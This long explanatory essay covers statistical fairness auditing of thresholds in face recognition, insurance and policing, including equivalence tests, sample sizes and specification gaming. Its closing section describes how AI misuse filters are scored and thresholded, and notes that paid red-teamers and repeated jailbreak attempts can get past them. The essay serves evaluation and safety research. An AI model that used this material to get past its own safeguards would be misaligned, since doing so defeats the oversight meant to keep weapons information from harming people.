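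As a shortcut, the insurer can get the same answer by calculating a 90% confidence interval for the ratio and checking whether the whole interval lies inside the margin. The level is 90% because each test leaves 5% at one end. The table applies this check to the ratio in the insurer's data, and to the gap with a margin of two percentage points.

| Threshold | 90% interval for the gap | Within 2 points? | 90% interval for the ratio | Within 0.80 to 1.25? |
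|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1.1 to 4.9 points | Not shown | 1.18 to 2.17 | Not shown |
| 80 | 0.1 to 1.9 points | Yes | 1.03 to 3.90 | Not shown |

At a threshold of 80, the insurer passed the significance test, but it fails an equivalence test on the ratio by a wide margin. With a tenth as many claimants, it might have one false positive in group A and two in group B. The significance test would then be even easier to pass, but the interval for the ratio would widen to about 0.3 to 15. A deployer who wants to pass an equivalence test therefore has a reason to collect more data.

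In a very large test, a difference between groups can be statistically significant yet within the margin. Tomek and colleagues would call such a difference real but too small to matter. A system judged only by a significance test would fail because of it.

Some audits with a margin put the burden of proof on whoever alleges a violation, rather than on the deployer. Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, start by assuming that the disparity is within the tolerance, and declare a violation only on strong evidence that it isn't. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) starts from the same assumption. This makes sense for a regulator about to fine a company, but it again makes a test with a small sample easy to pass. Tang and colleagues also offer a more sensitive version for early warnings, which raises more false alarms. Anyone reading an audit with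 a margin should check which assumption the data had to overturn.

### Who sets the margin, and in what units

A deployer who may choose any margin can pass any test, so the regulator or the buyer should choose the margin. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, a standard introduction for psychologists, recommends fixing the margin in advance. Tomek and colleagues think no universal rule exists, because the right margin depends on the consequences of acting on the result, but they want researchers to state and justify their choice.

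The margin also shouldn't be calculated from the test data. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* did this, so a smaller test gave a wider margin. One product that wrongly rejected 15.8% of people had a margin of 5.5 percentage points on either side.

*Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026) takes its margins from existing rules. One is the 5% limit on price gaps that Colorado's insurance regulator has drafted, and the other is the four-fifths ratio. An insurer passes only if it satisfies both. It fails if the whole confidence interval lies outside the margin. If the interval lies partly inside and partly outside, the result is "insufficient information", which does not count as a pass.

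When this test was applied to prices quoted by 34 car insurers in Illinois, all 34 failed. Quotes were $34 to $158 a year higher in areas where most residents were not white than in white areas of comparable risk. These results are more useful as an illustration of the method than as evidence against any insurer, because the quotes were for a single standard driver, the data described areas rather than people, and the industry disputes the measure of risk.

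The choice between a gap and a ratio matters a great deal. At a threshold of 80, the insurer passes with a two-point margin on the gap, even though it investigates honest people in group B twice as often. It would pass even more easily if it raised the threshold until nobody was investigated. So when an equivalence test uses a gap, a small sample no longer makes it easier to pass, but a high threshold still does.

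A ratio doesn't have this loophole, but it is undefined when an error rate is zero, as Vemury and Howard (2022) point out in *Fairness, Demographic Differentials, and ISO 19795-10 Updates*. It could also fail a system because one group gets one false alert in ten million and another gets two, a difference hardly anyone would notice. A sensible rule would probably combine a margin on the ratio with a cap on the error rate of the worst-off group. It should also require a minimum accuracy because, as Vemury and Howard note, a face recognition system can be perfectly fair by declaring every pair of faces a match.

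### How many false positives it takes

An equivalence test on rare errors needs a lot of data. When errors are rare, the logarithm of a count with expected value m has a variance of about 1/m. If each group has m expected false positives, the logarithm of the ratio of the two counts has a variance of about 2/m.

Suppose the two rates are truly equal, and the tester wants an 80% chance of passing. An equal system can fail at either end of the margin, so the tester can allow a 10% chance of failure at each. The logarithm of the margin must then be 1.645 + 1.282 = 2.927 standard deviations from zero, which gives

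m = 2 × 2.927² / (ln margin)² ≈ 17.1 / (ln margin)²

The last column of the table assumes an FPIR of 0.17%, which is about the rate the laboratory found when it tested Corsight's software at a threshold of 55.

| Largest ratio allowed | False positives per group below which no result can pass | False positives per group for an 80% chance | Independent trials per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 109 | 344 | 200,000 |
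| 1.5 | 33 | 104 | 61,000 |
| 2 | 12 | 36 | 21,000 |

That test produced seven false alerts. If they had been split four to three between two groups of equal size, the 90% interval for the ratio of their false-alert rates would have run from 0.4 to 4.7, even if every alert had been independent. For false alerts, the 3,988 walks provided only as much information as about 1,000 independent ones. Showing that the rates are within a factor of two would require a test about 40 times as large.

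These figures are for groups whose rates are exactly equal. If one group's rate is really 10% higher, which the margin of 1.25 allows, the tester needs about 720 false positives in the lower-rate group instead of 344. The formula in Huang and Hooker understates the number needed because it allows for failure at only one end of the margin. For equal groups, it gives about 248 false positives, and by the author's calculation the chance of passing would then be about 60% rather than 80%.

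### Testing where errors are common

Few police forces could recruit volunteers for 200,000 independent trials, let alone 200,000 for each group. The practical alternative is to run the test at a threshold where false positives are common and extrapolate to the threshold in use.

One way to reduce the number of trials needed is to lower the threshold. At a threshold of 40, the FPIR in the Corsight test was 2.93%, so testing for a margin of 1.25 would take about 12,000 independent trials per group, and a margin of two about 1,200. Researchers who study matching often use low thresholds. *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (2026) compares groups at thresholds where one in 1,000 pairs of different people match, over 30 times the rate NIST uses. It calculates confidence intervals by resampling people rather than pairs of images, which guards against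 counting the same unusual face many times.

Extrapolating from a lower threshold assumes that the ratio between the groups stays the same as the threshold rises, or changes in a known way. If scores are normally distributed, for example, a ratio of 1.10 at one standard deviation above the average would grow to about 1.23 at three, nearly reaching a margin of 1.25. The tester should therefore measure the ratio at several lenient thresholds, look for a trend, and leave room within the margin for it to continue. The result becomes less reliable the further the tester extrapolates.

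Testers can instead keep the threshold and lengthen the watchlist. The laboratory's list had 180,000 images; with a list of 2,000, the same precision would take about 18 million trials per group. This method requires no assumption about the tails, so it is the better choice when a tester has enough images. It does assume that false alerts grow in proportion to the length of the list for every group, and that the added faces resemble those on the real list. If half of the long list is women and the real one is nearly all men, the measured ratio will be wrong however many alerts the test produces.

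### Comparing groups at every threshold

If a fairness test covers every threshold, a deployer can't pass it by searching for a convenient one. Such a test can use a simultaneous confidence band around each group's error rate as the threshold varies. An ordinary 95% interval is valid only at a single threshold chosen beforehand, whereas a simultaneous 95% band has a 95% chance of containing the true rate at all thresholds at once.

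A band that holds at every threshold at once has to be wider. With n independent scores, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality gives a 95% band that extends √(ln(40)/2n) either side. For the insurer's 900 honest claimants in each group, that is 4.5 percentage points. This would be tolerable where half of a group is flagged, but it is nearly useless at a threshold of 80, where group A's false positive rate is 1%. Narrowing the band to 0.1 points either side would take about 1.8 million honest claimants. Some bands are narrower in the tail, but they are still imprecise when there are few errors to count.

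Testers also compare the groups' ROC curves, or the similar curves that plot missed matches against false matches. *A Rapid Test for Accuracy and Bias of Face Recognition Technology* (2025) plots these curves using only comparisons between faces from the same demographic group, since those are the hardest to tell apart. But a point on an ROC curve doesn't show which threshold produced it. Suppose everyone in one group, innocent or guilty, scores half a standard deviation higher than their counterparts in the other. The two ROC curves are identical, yet at a shared threshold two standard deviations above the average for innocent people in the lower-scoring group, the system falsely flags innocent people in the higher-scoring group 2.9 times as often. Identical curves therefore show only that the software could treat the groups equally if each had its own threshold.

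Some face recognition research has a similar problem. *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026) warns that choosing the most accurate threshold for each group separately, as one common benchmark does, makes results look fairer than they are.

A third approach, which Han and colleagues recommend, is to compare the groups' whole score distributions. This can miss a disparity in the tail. If the two distributions are identical except that 0.5% of one group and 0.1% of the other score above the threshold in use, the distributions never differ by more than 0.4 percentage points, but the false positive rates differ by a factor of five. Comparing average scores is even cruder. Huang and Hooker acknowledge that their criterion, strictly applied, requires equal price distributions, but their test compares only the averages.

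Scores carry more information than yes-or-no decisions, so audits based on them can require fewer queries. Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, found that the reduction could be large, though not for every measure of fairness. They describe these audits as surrogates for a test of the actual decisions, which seems right and applies to all the measures in this part. These measures are useful for choosing software before anyone has set the threshold, but only the threshold in use affects the people a system flags. A claim about how the system treats them therefore needs a test at that threshold or a defensible extrapolation to it.

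### Many groups at once

A system can treat men and women equally, and Black and white people equally, and still treat Black women badly. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2017) studied audits of large collections of such subgroups and showed that finding the badly treated ones is computationally about as hard as a difficult machine learning problem. These audits are also statistically difficult, because an auditor who checks 50 small groups will find some large differences by chance.

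In *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, Cherian and Candès (2023) distinguish certifying that a model performs adequately for certain groups from flagging groups for which it doesn't. They consider a false certificate worse than a false flag, so they hold certificates to a higher standard. In most of their examples, they limit the chance of issuing even one false certificate to 10%, while for flags they limit only the average share that are wrong to 10%.

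To certify groups, an auditor can resample the test data many times and record, for each resample, the largest difference from the original results in any group. The spread of these differences determines how wide each group's confidence interval must be for all the intervals to hold at the same time. Small groups get wider intervals. This method is less conservative than dividing the significance level by the number of groups because it accounts for people who belong to more than one group.

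In simulations, the method certified few groups when data were scarce, as it should. In one, it certified about 15% of the groups that deserved it with 100 observations and 71% with 1,600. The method's guarantees apply to large samples. In another simulation, with 100 observations, the chance of a false certificate was 14.5% instead of the intended 10%.

The researchers also applied the method to COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, and flagged groups whose false positive rate was at least five percentage points above the average. They flagged nearly every group of defendants under 25, which suggests that part of the well-known disparity for Black defendants is concentrated among the young.

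An equivalence test of the claim that every group is within the margin needs no correction for the number of groups, because the claim fails if any group fails. But a fair system may then be unlikely to pass. With ten independent comparisons, each with an 80% chance of passing, the chance of passing all ten is 11%. To raise that to 80% with a margin of 1.25, the tester would need about 620 false positives in each group instead of 344.

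Some groups will always be too small for a conclusive test. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends reporting them as unresolved, along with their size, the confidence interval and the smallest disparity the test could have detected. An auditor who suspects harm in such a group can look at other evidence, such as which features the model uses and how staff apply its output. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) found in experiments that fairness measures built on hypothesis tests can encourage developers to gather more data, which is the better remedy in the long run.

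### Monitoring after launch

A system in use eventually produces more data than any trial. But an auditor who runs an ordinary significance test every week will sooner or later get a significant result even if the system is fair, because each test is another chance of a false alarm.

*Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) presents a fairness test based on betting. The auditor starts with an imaginary £1 and bets on each new batch of cases that the groups will fare differently. If the system is fair, the bets don't make money on average, and the chance that the balance ever reaches £20 is at most 5%. The auditor can therefore check the balance after every batch and raise the alarm at £20. The method also handles changes to the model or the population, which a one-off test can't.

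A test that raises no alarm has only failed to find a difference. To support a claim of equal treatment, the auditor would have to bet against the opposite assumption, that the disparity is at least as large as the margin. In the audits designed by Pitsiorlas and colleagues, the auditor finds compliance, finds a violation, or runs out of queries without reaching a verdict. Systems close to the limit often got no verdict. The stopping rules are practical ones, without exact guarantees on error rates.

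Monitoring is slow when errors are rare. The Met counted ten false alerts in a year. Even if its crowds were split evenly between two groups with equal false alert rates, the force would need about seven years to collect the 72 false alerts required for a margin of two, and about 70 years to collect enough for a margin of 1.25. It would also need to know how many people from each group walked past, and it doesn't have those counts.

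### Making it unprofitable to gamble on a pass

A company that knows its system is unfair may still pay for a test, hoping to pass by luck. Statisticians call the study of this problem principal-agent hypothesis testing, where the principal is the regulator and the agent is the company.

Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2022), in *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, give the example of a drug trial that costs $10 million and approves 5% of ineffective drugs. If approval is worth $100 million, a company with an ineffective drug would lose $5 million on average by running the trial, so it doesn't run it. If approval is worth $1 billion, the company would gain $40 million on average. If companies then test 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one, and the trial approves 80% of effective drugs, 56% of approved drugs will be ineffective. To deter companies from testing ineffective drugs, the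 chance of a false pass must be no higher than the cost of the test divided by the profit from passing, a bound that *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) traces to work by Tetenov in 2016.

The same arithmetic shows that the usual fairness test is weak. A system with true false positive rates of 1% and 2% would pass the insurer's significance test 59% of the time. If the test cost £100,000, a vendor with that system would profit on average from any contract worth more than about £170,000. An equivalence test at the 5% level would raise the break-even contract value to at least £2 million. For a £10 million contract, the buyer should insist on a 1% level.

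A vendor that expects to lose money on one test can't expect to profit by repeating it if every attempt costs the full amount and uses fresh data. But trying ten thresholds on the same data costs almost nothing. Bates and colleagues assume that the company can't influence the result once it has entered the trial, so their guarantee would hold for a fairness test only if someone had fixed the threshold before the test began.

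A regulator can also tie the reward to the strength of the evidence instead of setting a single pass mark. Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026), in *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, extend this idea to trials that the company may stop at any time. The evidence works like the balance in the betting method, so an unfair system has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 and a 1 in 100 chance of ever reaching 100. If the trial costs £100,000, the regulator could grant a licence worth £1 million at 20 and another worth £5 million at 100. Each licence would be worth at most £50,000 on average to a company with an unfair system, so the company could not expect to profit. For facial recognition, the first licence might cover one city and the second the whole country.

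This works less well when a police force tests its own system, because the force pays for the test with public money and the benefit of passing is hard to value in money.

### What the biometric standard requires

ISO/IEC 19795-10, the standard for testing whether biometric systems perform differently across demographic groups, requires testers to write a plan before the evaluation (ISO/IEC, 2024). The plan must name the groups, the measures of performance and disparity, and the size of difference that matters. It must also justify a target sample size and set target rates for false alarms and missed differences. The standard recommends, but does not require, that the plan specify the statistical tests.

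The standard allows testers to state a disparity as a gap or a ratio. For more than two groups, they can compare the worst error rate with the geometric mean of all the groups' rates, or calculate the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. The Gini coefficient summarizes the spread between groups in one number but doesn't show which group is worst off. According to *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning*, the standard recommends applying the same threshold to every group. It also covers comparing the scores themselves and reporting how the operator manages the threshold.

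The standard, which ISO/IEC marked for revision in January 2025, does not specify how much disparity is acceptable. Regulators or buyers may set a limit, which would be a natural margin for an equivalence test. Until they do, a tester can write a careful plan and still have no agreed margin to test against.

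## How to judge whether a chosen threshold is sound or games the test

The biometric standard sets no limit on disparity, so anyone who reads that a system passed a fairness test has to judge the choice of threshold themselves. Critics who distrust the choice tend to call it gaming, a term that in AI research also covers cases where nobody cheats.

### Gaming without a cheat

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines its title term as behaviour that satisfies the "literal specification of an objective" without achieving what the designer intended. In one example, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's bottom face. The arm flipped the red brick over instead. Krakovna and colleagues blame the specification, not the learning algorithm.

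They also concede that there is no objective way to separate gaming from a clever solution. The flipped brick is at one end of a spectrum. Move 37, which the program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol, is at the other end. It surprised human experts and turned out to be pivotal. Somebody has to know what the objective was for to tell gaming from a clever solution.

An algorithm passes a fairness test that requires "no significant difference" if the p-value is above 0.05. The test is presumably meant to stop one group from bearing more of the errors. A better algorithm can raise the p-value, but so can a higher threshold or a smaller group of volunteers.

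Economists have an older name for the problem. As *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) recounts, it began with a remark by Charles Goodhart about monetary policy in 1975, which Keith Hoskin reworded and Marilyn Strathern popularised in 1997. In its usual form, Goodhart's law is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four ways in which this happens, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises. All four can affect thresholds:

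- In the regressional kind, the measure differs from the goal, for instance because of noise. A deployer who keeps the threshold with the smallest observed gap is partly choosing luck.
- In the extremal kind, the measure stops tracking the goal at extreme values. A non-significant difference is some evidence of a small disparity when false alerts are common, and almost none when there are hardly any.
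- In the causal kind, changing the measure does not change the goal. Testing fewer people raises the p-value but does nothing for the people the system flags.
- In the adversarial kind, somebody manipulates the measure on purpose.

Only the adversarial kind requires intent. A police force could fall into the others without anyone doing anything wrong. Suppose a laboratory recruits enough volunteers to measure missed matches but records too few false alerts at high thresholds to compare demographic groups. It correctly reports the thresholds at which it found no significant difference. The force picks the lowest of them because it catches the most suspects, and its press office shortens the finding to "no bias". Each step is defensible, but the force has chosen roughly the threshold at which the test lost the statistical power to detect a difference. Essex Police's procedure, which ordinarily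 requires a threshold at or above the value where no bias "is detected", makes that selection automatic.

Outsiders find it hard to tell when a threshold games the test. *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?*, an article about health service targets, lists four situations that look identical once an organisation reports that it has met its target. All may be well. Performance may be good where it was measured but bad elsewhere, as when a system equalises false alerts but not missed matches. The organisation may have met the target without achieving the target's purpose. Or it may have missed the target and used ambiguity to hide this, which is easy if a statement about fairness leaves out the settings.

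### The case that the choice is sound

Training does not set a decision threshold, so somebody has to choose it, and it is reasonable for that person to consider the effect on different groups. South Wales Police lost part of the *Bridges* case because it had not tried to find out about bias. Black and colleagues' proposal that lenders, employers and landlords should have to search for less discriminatory models rests on a similar idea. If organisations have a duty to look for a fairer model, it is hard to see why looking for a fairer threshold would be misconduct.

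A stricter threshold also can't increase the number of people wrongly flagged in any group. When the laboratory raised the threshold on NEC's software from 0.56 to 0.60, the software falsely matched fewer people in every ethnic group. Black volunteers benefited most, and that benefit didn't depend on the p-value.

A police force can also say that it followed expert advice. Few forces employ anyone qualified to question the National Physical Laboratory's recommendation, and choosing a different threshold would look worse. This is a good defence against a charge of bad faith, but it doesn't make the test any larger, and it covers only the claim that the laboratory actually made.

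### The case against

A system may pass a fairness test only because the test has lost statistical power. This happened in the Corsight test when the threshold rose from 40 to 55, since the ratio between women and men hardly changed. A police force that cites the result at 55 as evidence of equal treatment is relying on a shortage of data.

The harm may also have moved to people the fairness claim doesn't mention. This happened in the laboratory's test of the police database software, where a threshold of 0.90 removed the false matches but left more Black people unrecognised.

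A threshold is also easy to move back. Police chiefs reversed the higher threshold on the database within about a month, whereas a force that has replaced a biased algorithm needs some effort to restore the old one. A fairness claim that depends on a threshold is therefore less durable than one that depends on better software.

### Whether fairness is about relative or absolute burdens

Part of the disagreement is philosophical. The laboratory's estimates imply that, with a London watchlist of 10,000, raising the threshold on NEC's software from 0.56 to 0.60 cuts a Black woman's risk of a false alert by about four-fifths. She is still more than twice as likely as a white passer-by to trigger one. Whether she is now treated fairly depends on whether fairness is about her own risk or how it compares with other people's.

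Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, set out the main positions. Strict egalitarians think equality is good in itself, so inequality is bad even when it has no further bad effects. The philosopher Larry Temkin is a leading defender of equality's intrinsic value, though he, like most egalitarians, also values other things. Matthias Kuppler and colleagues have endorsed the strict view for algorithms because they think nobody could adequately justify distributing prediction errors unequally.

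The standard reply is the levelling-down objection, which Derek Parfit made famous. If equality is good in itself, then abolishing public housing would be in one respect better than sharing it out unequally, even though it would help nobody. Parfit proposed giving priority to benefits for people who are worse off instead. John Rawls would accept inequalities that benefit the worst off, and Harry Frankfurt thought what matters is whether everyone has enough.

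Some rules for choosing a threshold resemble these theories. NIST's advice to limit false positives for the worst-affected group is close to Rawls's theory. The College of Policing's limit of one false alert in 1,000, when the laboratory applies it to each group, requires enough protection for each, like Frankfurt's theory. Tests for equal rates are egalitarian.

Mittelstadt and colleagues complain that machine learning researchers have adopted strict egalitarianism by default, because they measure only the difference between groups. They imagine a cancer screening system that misses more cancers in Black patients than in white patients. Once its developers have improved detection for Black patients as far as they can, they could still close the gap by missing more cancers in white patients. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran standard examples from two popular fairness toolkits and found that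 both narrowed gaps partly by making results worse for the better-off group. They would keep measures of equality as a warning sign, but require a minimum level of performance for every group.

Raising an alert threshold reduces false alerts for innocent passers-by in every group, but the system also finds fewer of the people it is meant to find in every group.

Even people who aren't strict egalitarians can have reason to care about the ratio, because inequality is often objectionable for its effects, such as stigma, as the philosopher T. M. Scanlon has argued. Eight of the ten people the Met wrongly flagged in a year were Black, and a burden that falls mostly on one group can lead others to see its members as suspects, even if it is rare. It also gives everybody else little reason to demand better software. Still, a Black woman whom the police wrongly stop is no better off if they wrongly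 stop a white man as well. For false alerts, the absolute risk seems to be the better measure of harm, while the ratio seems more useful for judging whether the software has a fault that somebody should fix.

### Six questions about a chosen threshold

There is no objective test for gaming, so the practical approach is to ask about the threshold's history, the evidence for it and the claims people make about it.

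A reviewer can ask whether anyone would choose the threshold if no fairness test existed, for example because of a cost calculation, a supplier's default or a limit on staff time. If there is no such reason, the threshold's only merit may be that it passes the test. But the deployer may also have raised the threshold because the test revealed a real harm, which is what fairness tests are for. In that case, the deployer should be able to show how much the harm fell.

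If the threshold was fixed before anyone saw the data, the test checked a prediction. Otherwise, some of the apparent fairness may be luck, as it was for the lender who could try ten splits and report only the best one.

Asking whether the threshold would still pass a test ten times larger can show whether it passed because the disparity is small or because the test had too little data. Ten times as much independent data shrinks the standard error by a factor of about 3.2, so if the observed difference stayed the same, any result with a p-value below about 0.54 would become significant. This is only a rough check, because the observed difference may be partly luck. A large enough test will also detect trivial differences, so the deployer still needs to set a margin for acceptable ones. *Fairness Hacking* gives the example of a millimetre's difference in average height.

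Did the tester examine missed detections as well as false alarms? If not, a disparity that seems to have disappeared may have moved from false alarms to missed detections.

It matters whether the threshold is locked, because a test result at one threshold describes the system in use only while it runs at that threshold. Locking could still allow changes, as long as a named person approves each one, gives reasons and reports what the test found at the new threshold.

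The last check is whether the public claim is as narrow as the finding. "Not biased" is too broad, because a narrow claim specifies the software version, threshold, watchlist and type of error, along with the smallest disparity that the test could reliably have detected.

### The questions applied to four cases

For the police database, the table considers the lower threshold that the chiefs restored in October 2024.

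| Question | London, 0.60 | Essex, 55 | Police database | Memphis, 66 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen if no fairness test existed? | Probably; it was the supplier's default | Yes; in use before either study | Yes; it produces more leads | No; it was the score needed for the four-fifths rule |
| Fixed before the data? | Partly; the default came first, the recommendation afterwards | Yes, though the force reviewed it afterwards | No; the chiefs restored it knowing the results | No |
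| Survives a test ten times larger? | Probably not | Probably not | There was no pass to survive; the disparity was large | The ratio of 0.83 might; a significance test would not |
| Misses tested? | Yes; p = 0.051 for Black women | Yes; the two studies disagree | Yes | No; nobody had validated the cutoff |
| Locked in use? | No, though the Met has moved up to 0.64 | No; officers may go lower | No | Yes; one exam, one final cutoff |
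| Claim as narrow as the finding? | No | No | No | No |

Adding up the answers would be a mistake. Essex chose its threshold early and for reasons unrelated to the studies, but a larger test would probably have reversed its passing result. Memphis has the worst history because the city's psychologist lowered the cutoff after seeing the results, but the original cutoff of 70 measured competence no better.

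The database case isn't gaming, because the restored threshold met no fairness criterion. Police chiefs knew about the disparity and accepted it to get leads. People in the database may well be worse off than if the police had gamed the test by raising the threshold.

The London case shows why it helps to judge a threshold separately from the claims made about it. Setting the threshold at 0.60 rather than 0.56 was a good decision, and moving to 0.64 may have been better, depending on how much the missed matches matter. But the statement that the algorithm did not show bias was wrong. In all four cases somebody claimed more than the evidence supported, which is also the easiest of these faults to fix.

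### The ACLU, Amazon and the choice between 80% and 99%

Critics of a system can also choose a threshold that suits their case. In July 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) tested Rekognition, a face recognition service that Amazon was selling to police. Snow (2018) reports in *Amazon's Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots* that the ACLU used Amazon's default settings to search 25,000 public arrest photographs for every member of Congress. The software falsely matched 28 members. Nearly 40% of those were people of colour, who made up 20% of Congress. These figures imply that the software falsely matched about 10% of the members of colour and 4% of the others (p ≈ 0.01).

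The default setting returned any match with a score of at least 80%. An Amazon spokeswoman said 80% was acceptable for "photos of hot dogs, chairs, animals" but not for this purpose, according to WHYY's *Facial recognition software wrongly identifies 28 lawmakers as crime suspects*. Amazon first said that it guided police to use at least 95%. Its blog post of 27 July recommended 99%, according to the excerpt in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition* (2018). The ACLU (2018) noted that Amazon's figure had gone from 80% to 99% in 48 hours, and that a 2017 blog post by Amazon and an Oregon sheriff's office had used 85% to search arrest photographs.

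Early in 2019, the same sheriff's office told Gizmodo that it used no threshold. *About-Face*, an analysis by the Washington watchdog group POGO, describes a system that showed officers the five closest faces, however low their scores. An Amazon executive defended this by saying that a person reviewed every lead. Amazon then issued guidelines that again called for a 99% threshold.

The ACLU had a good reason to use 80%, since that was the default. But it published results for only one threshold, a lenient one, and did not measure missed matches. It also chose the database, whose make-up can affect the disparity. Amazon's 99% was sensible advice for police but a poor answer to the charge of bias. Even if a repeat of the test at 99% had produced no false matches, the rule of three would have shown only that the false-match rate for the hundred or so members of colour was probably below 3%.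 The ACLU's threshold was also stricter than the sheriff's practice, so its test, if anything, understated how often officers there would see a wrong face.

A critic who searches for a bad result can nearly always find one. *Fairness Hacking* simulates an unbiased algorithm and 100 people with 1,000 random attributes, and by chance, the algorithm looks biased on some of those attributes. In real data on medical spending, eight of 12 fairness measures pointed to bias against Black people and four to bias against white people. Correcting for multiple tests helps here because the critic wants a significant result. In the same data, a 12-point racial gap in true positive rates was significant on its own but not after correcting for the 134 attributes a critic could have tried.

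The ACLU's whole test cost $12.33, so either side could have afforded to publish the results at every threshold from 80% to 99%.

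## Thresholds of misuse filters on AI models

Companies that run AI chatbots face much the same choice as Amazon did between thresholds of 80% and 99%. Their models can provide enough information about chemistry and biology to help someone make a weapon, so the companies add a misuse filter, a classifier that scores users' questions and the model's answers. If the score reaches a threshold, the filter blocks the exchange. The filter produces a false positive when it blocks a legitimate question and a miss when it lets a dangerous answer through.

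### How a filter scores text

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published the most detail. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe a filter made of two classifiers, both language models. The developers write a "constitution", a plain-English list of permitted and forbidden content. It permits explaining high-school chemistry, for example, but not how to purify restricted chemicals. Another model writes examples of both, and the two classifiers learn from them.

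One classifier scores the user's prompt. The other scores the answer as the model writes it, estimating after every token (a word or part of a word) the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. The answer stops as soon as one estimate exceeds the threshold, so a long answer has more chances of a false positive.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reduce that problem by averaging scores over neighbouring tokens. Their system also has two thresholds. A linear probe, a simple formula applied to the model's internal activity, scores every exchange with very little computation. If the score passes the first threshold, a larger classifier scores the exchange too, and the system refuses if a weighted average of the two scores passes the second. When Anthropic ran the system on real traffic in December 2025, about 5.5% of the traffic went to the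 larger classifier, and the system flagged 0.05%. The first threshold can be low because crossing it triggers more computation but does not by itself cause a refusal.

### One correct flag in 106

Suppose one request in 100,000 is harmful, and a misuse filter detects 95% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. Out of 10 million requests, the filter would catch 95 of the 100 harmful ones and flag about 10,000 harmless ones, so only about 1 in 106 flags would be correct.

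Suppose a higher threshold cuts the false positive rate to 0.01% and detection to 80%, so that about 1 flag in 13 or 14 is correct. The company refuses 9,000 fewer honest requests and lets through 15 more harmful ones, or 600 refusals avoided for each extra miss. As with the insurer, whether to accept that trade depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Refusing 600 honest requests is easy to defend if it withholds one usable weapon recipe, but not if it stops one spam email.

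The right threshold also depends on what happens after a flag. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 passes flagged requests to a weaker model, which annoys users less than a refusal and so justifies a lower threshold. Closing someone's account over a single flag would be much harder to justify when 105 of every 106 flags are wrong.

People can also get past a filter with a 95% detection rate by trying repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, someone who made 14 attempts would probably get through at least once. In practice, a trick that has failed will often fail again, and making a weapon takes many correct answers rather than one. Anthropic therefore concentrates on "universal" jailbreaks, which get round the safeguards on the great majority of dangerous questions in a field.

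### Anthropic's filters of 2025

Sharma and colleagues report on three filters. Two cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and one covers only chemical weapons.

| Filter | Refusals on Claude.ai | Evidence that it stops misuse |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN prototype | About 44% of traffic | No universal jailbreak in over 3,000 hours of paid attacks |
| Chemical weapons | 0.38 percentage points more than without the filter | Over 95% of held-out jailbreak attempts refused, against 14% without it |
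| Improved CBRN filter | About 1.74% of traffic | Fewer successes than against the prototype, on a sample of old attacks |

The researchers measured the chemical weapons filter's detection rate on attacks they had assembled, and its refusal rate on 5,000 real conversations. Using different traffic is hard to avoid, because a random sample of real traffic contains too few harmful requests to measure detection. The 95% detection rate therefore applies to those particular attacks, and real attackers may use others. The 0.38-point increase in the refusal rate amounts to 19 conversations, so by the author's calculation the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.55 points.

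Sharma and colleagues chose the thresholds by trying combinations for the two classifiers and keeping the one that detected the most jailbreak attempts within fixed limits on false positives. Under one limit, false positives could rise by at most half a percentage point on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations. This procedure is sensible because the company decides in advance how many honest users it is prepared to refuse.

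The results also depend on the threshold used to grade answers. For the prototype, an attack counted as answering a question if the answer was at least half as detailed as an unfiltered model's. Nine of the 113 reports met that threshold on more than six of the ten questions. When the researchers required full detail, no report answered more than five.

### The successors

Cunningham and colleagues used a simpler rule for most of their comparisons, setting the threshold so that a filter refused 0.1% of WildChat. They paid people to attack four systems and counted "high-risk vulnerabilities", meaning attacks that, on more than five of eight questions, got answers at least half as detailed as an unfiltered model's.

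| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Refusals, share of production queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt 2025 design | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Single classifier reading prompt and answer together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final version, with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The first two systems had the same refusal rate on WildChat, but the older design refused almost twice as many production queries. So the same threshold may give different false positive rates on different sets of conversations.

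The paper's introduction compares the final system's 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, a drop of almost nine-tenths between figures that measure different things. The earlier figure is an increase in refused conversations, while the new one is a share of queries, and a conversation can contain many queries. The filters also cover different weapons. The final system refuses about a third less than the researchers' own rebuild of the old design, but more than the two-stage version did. Its clearest advantage is that it needs only an eighth of the two-stage version's computing.

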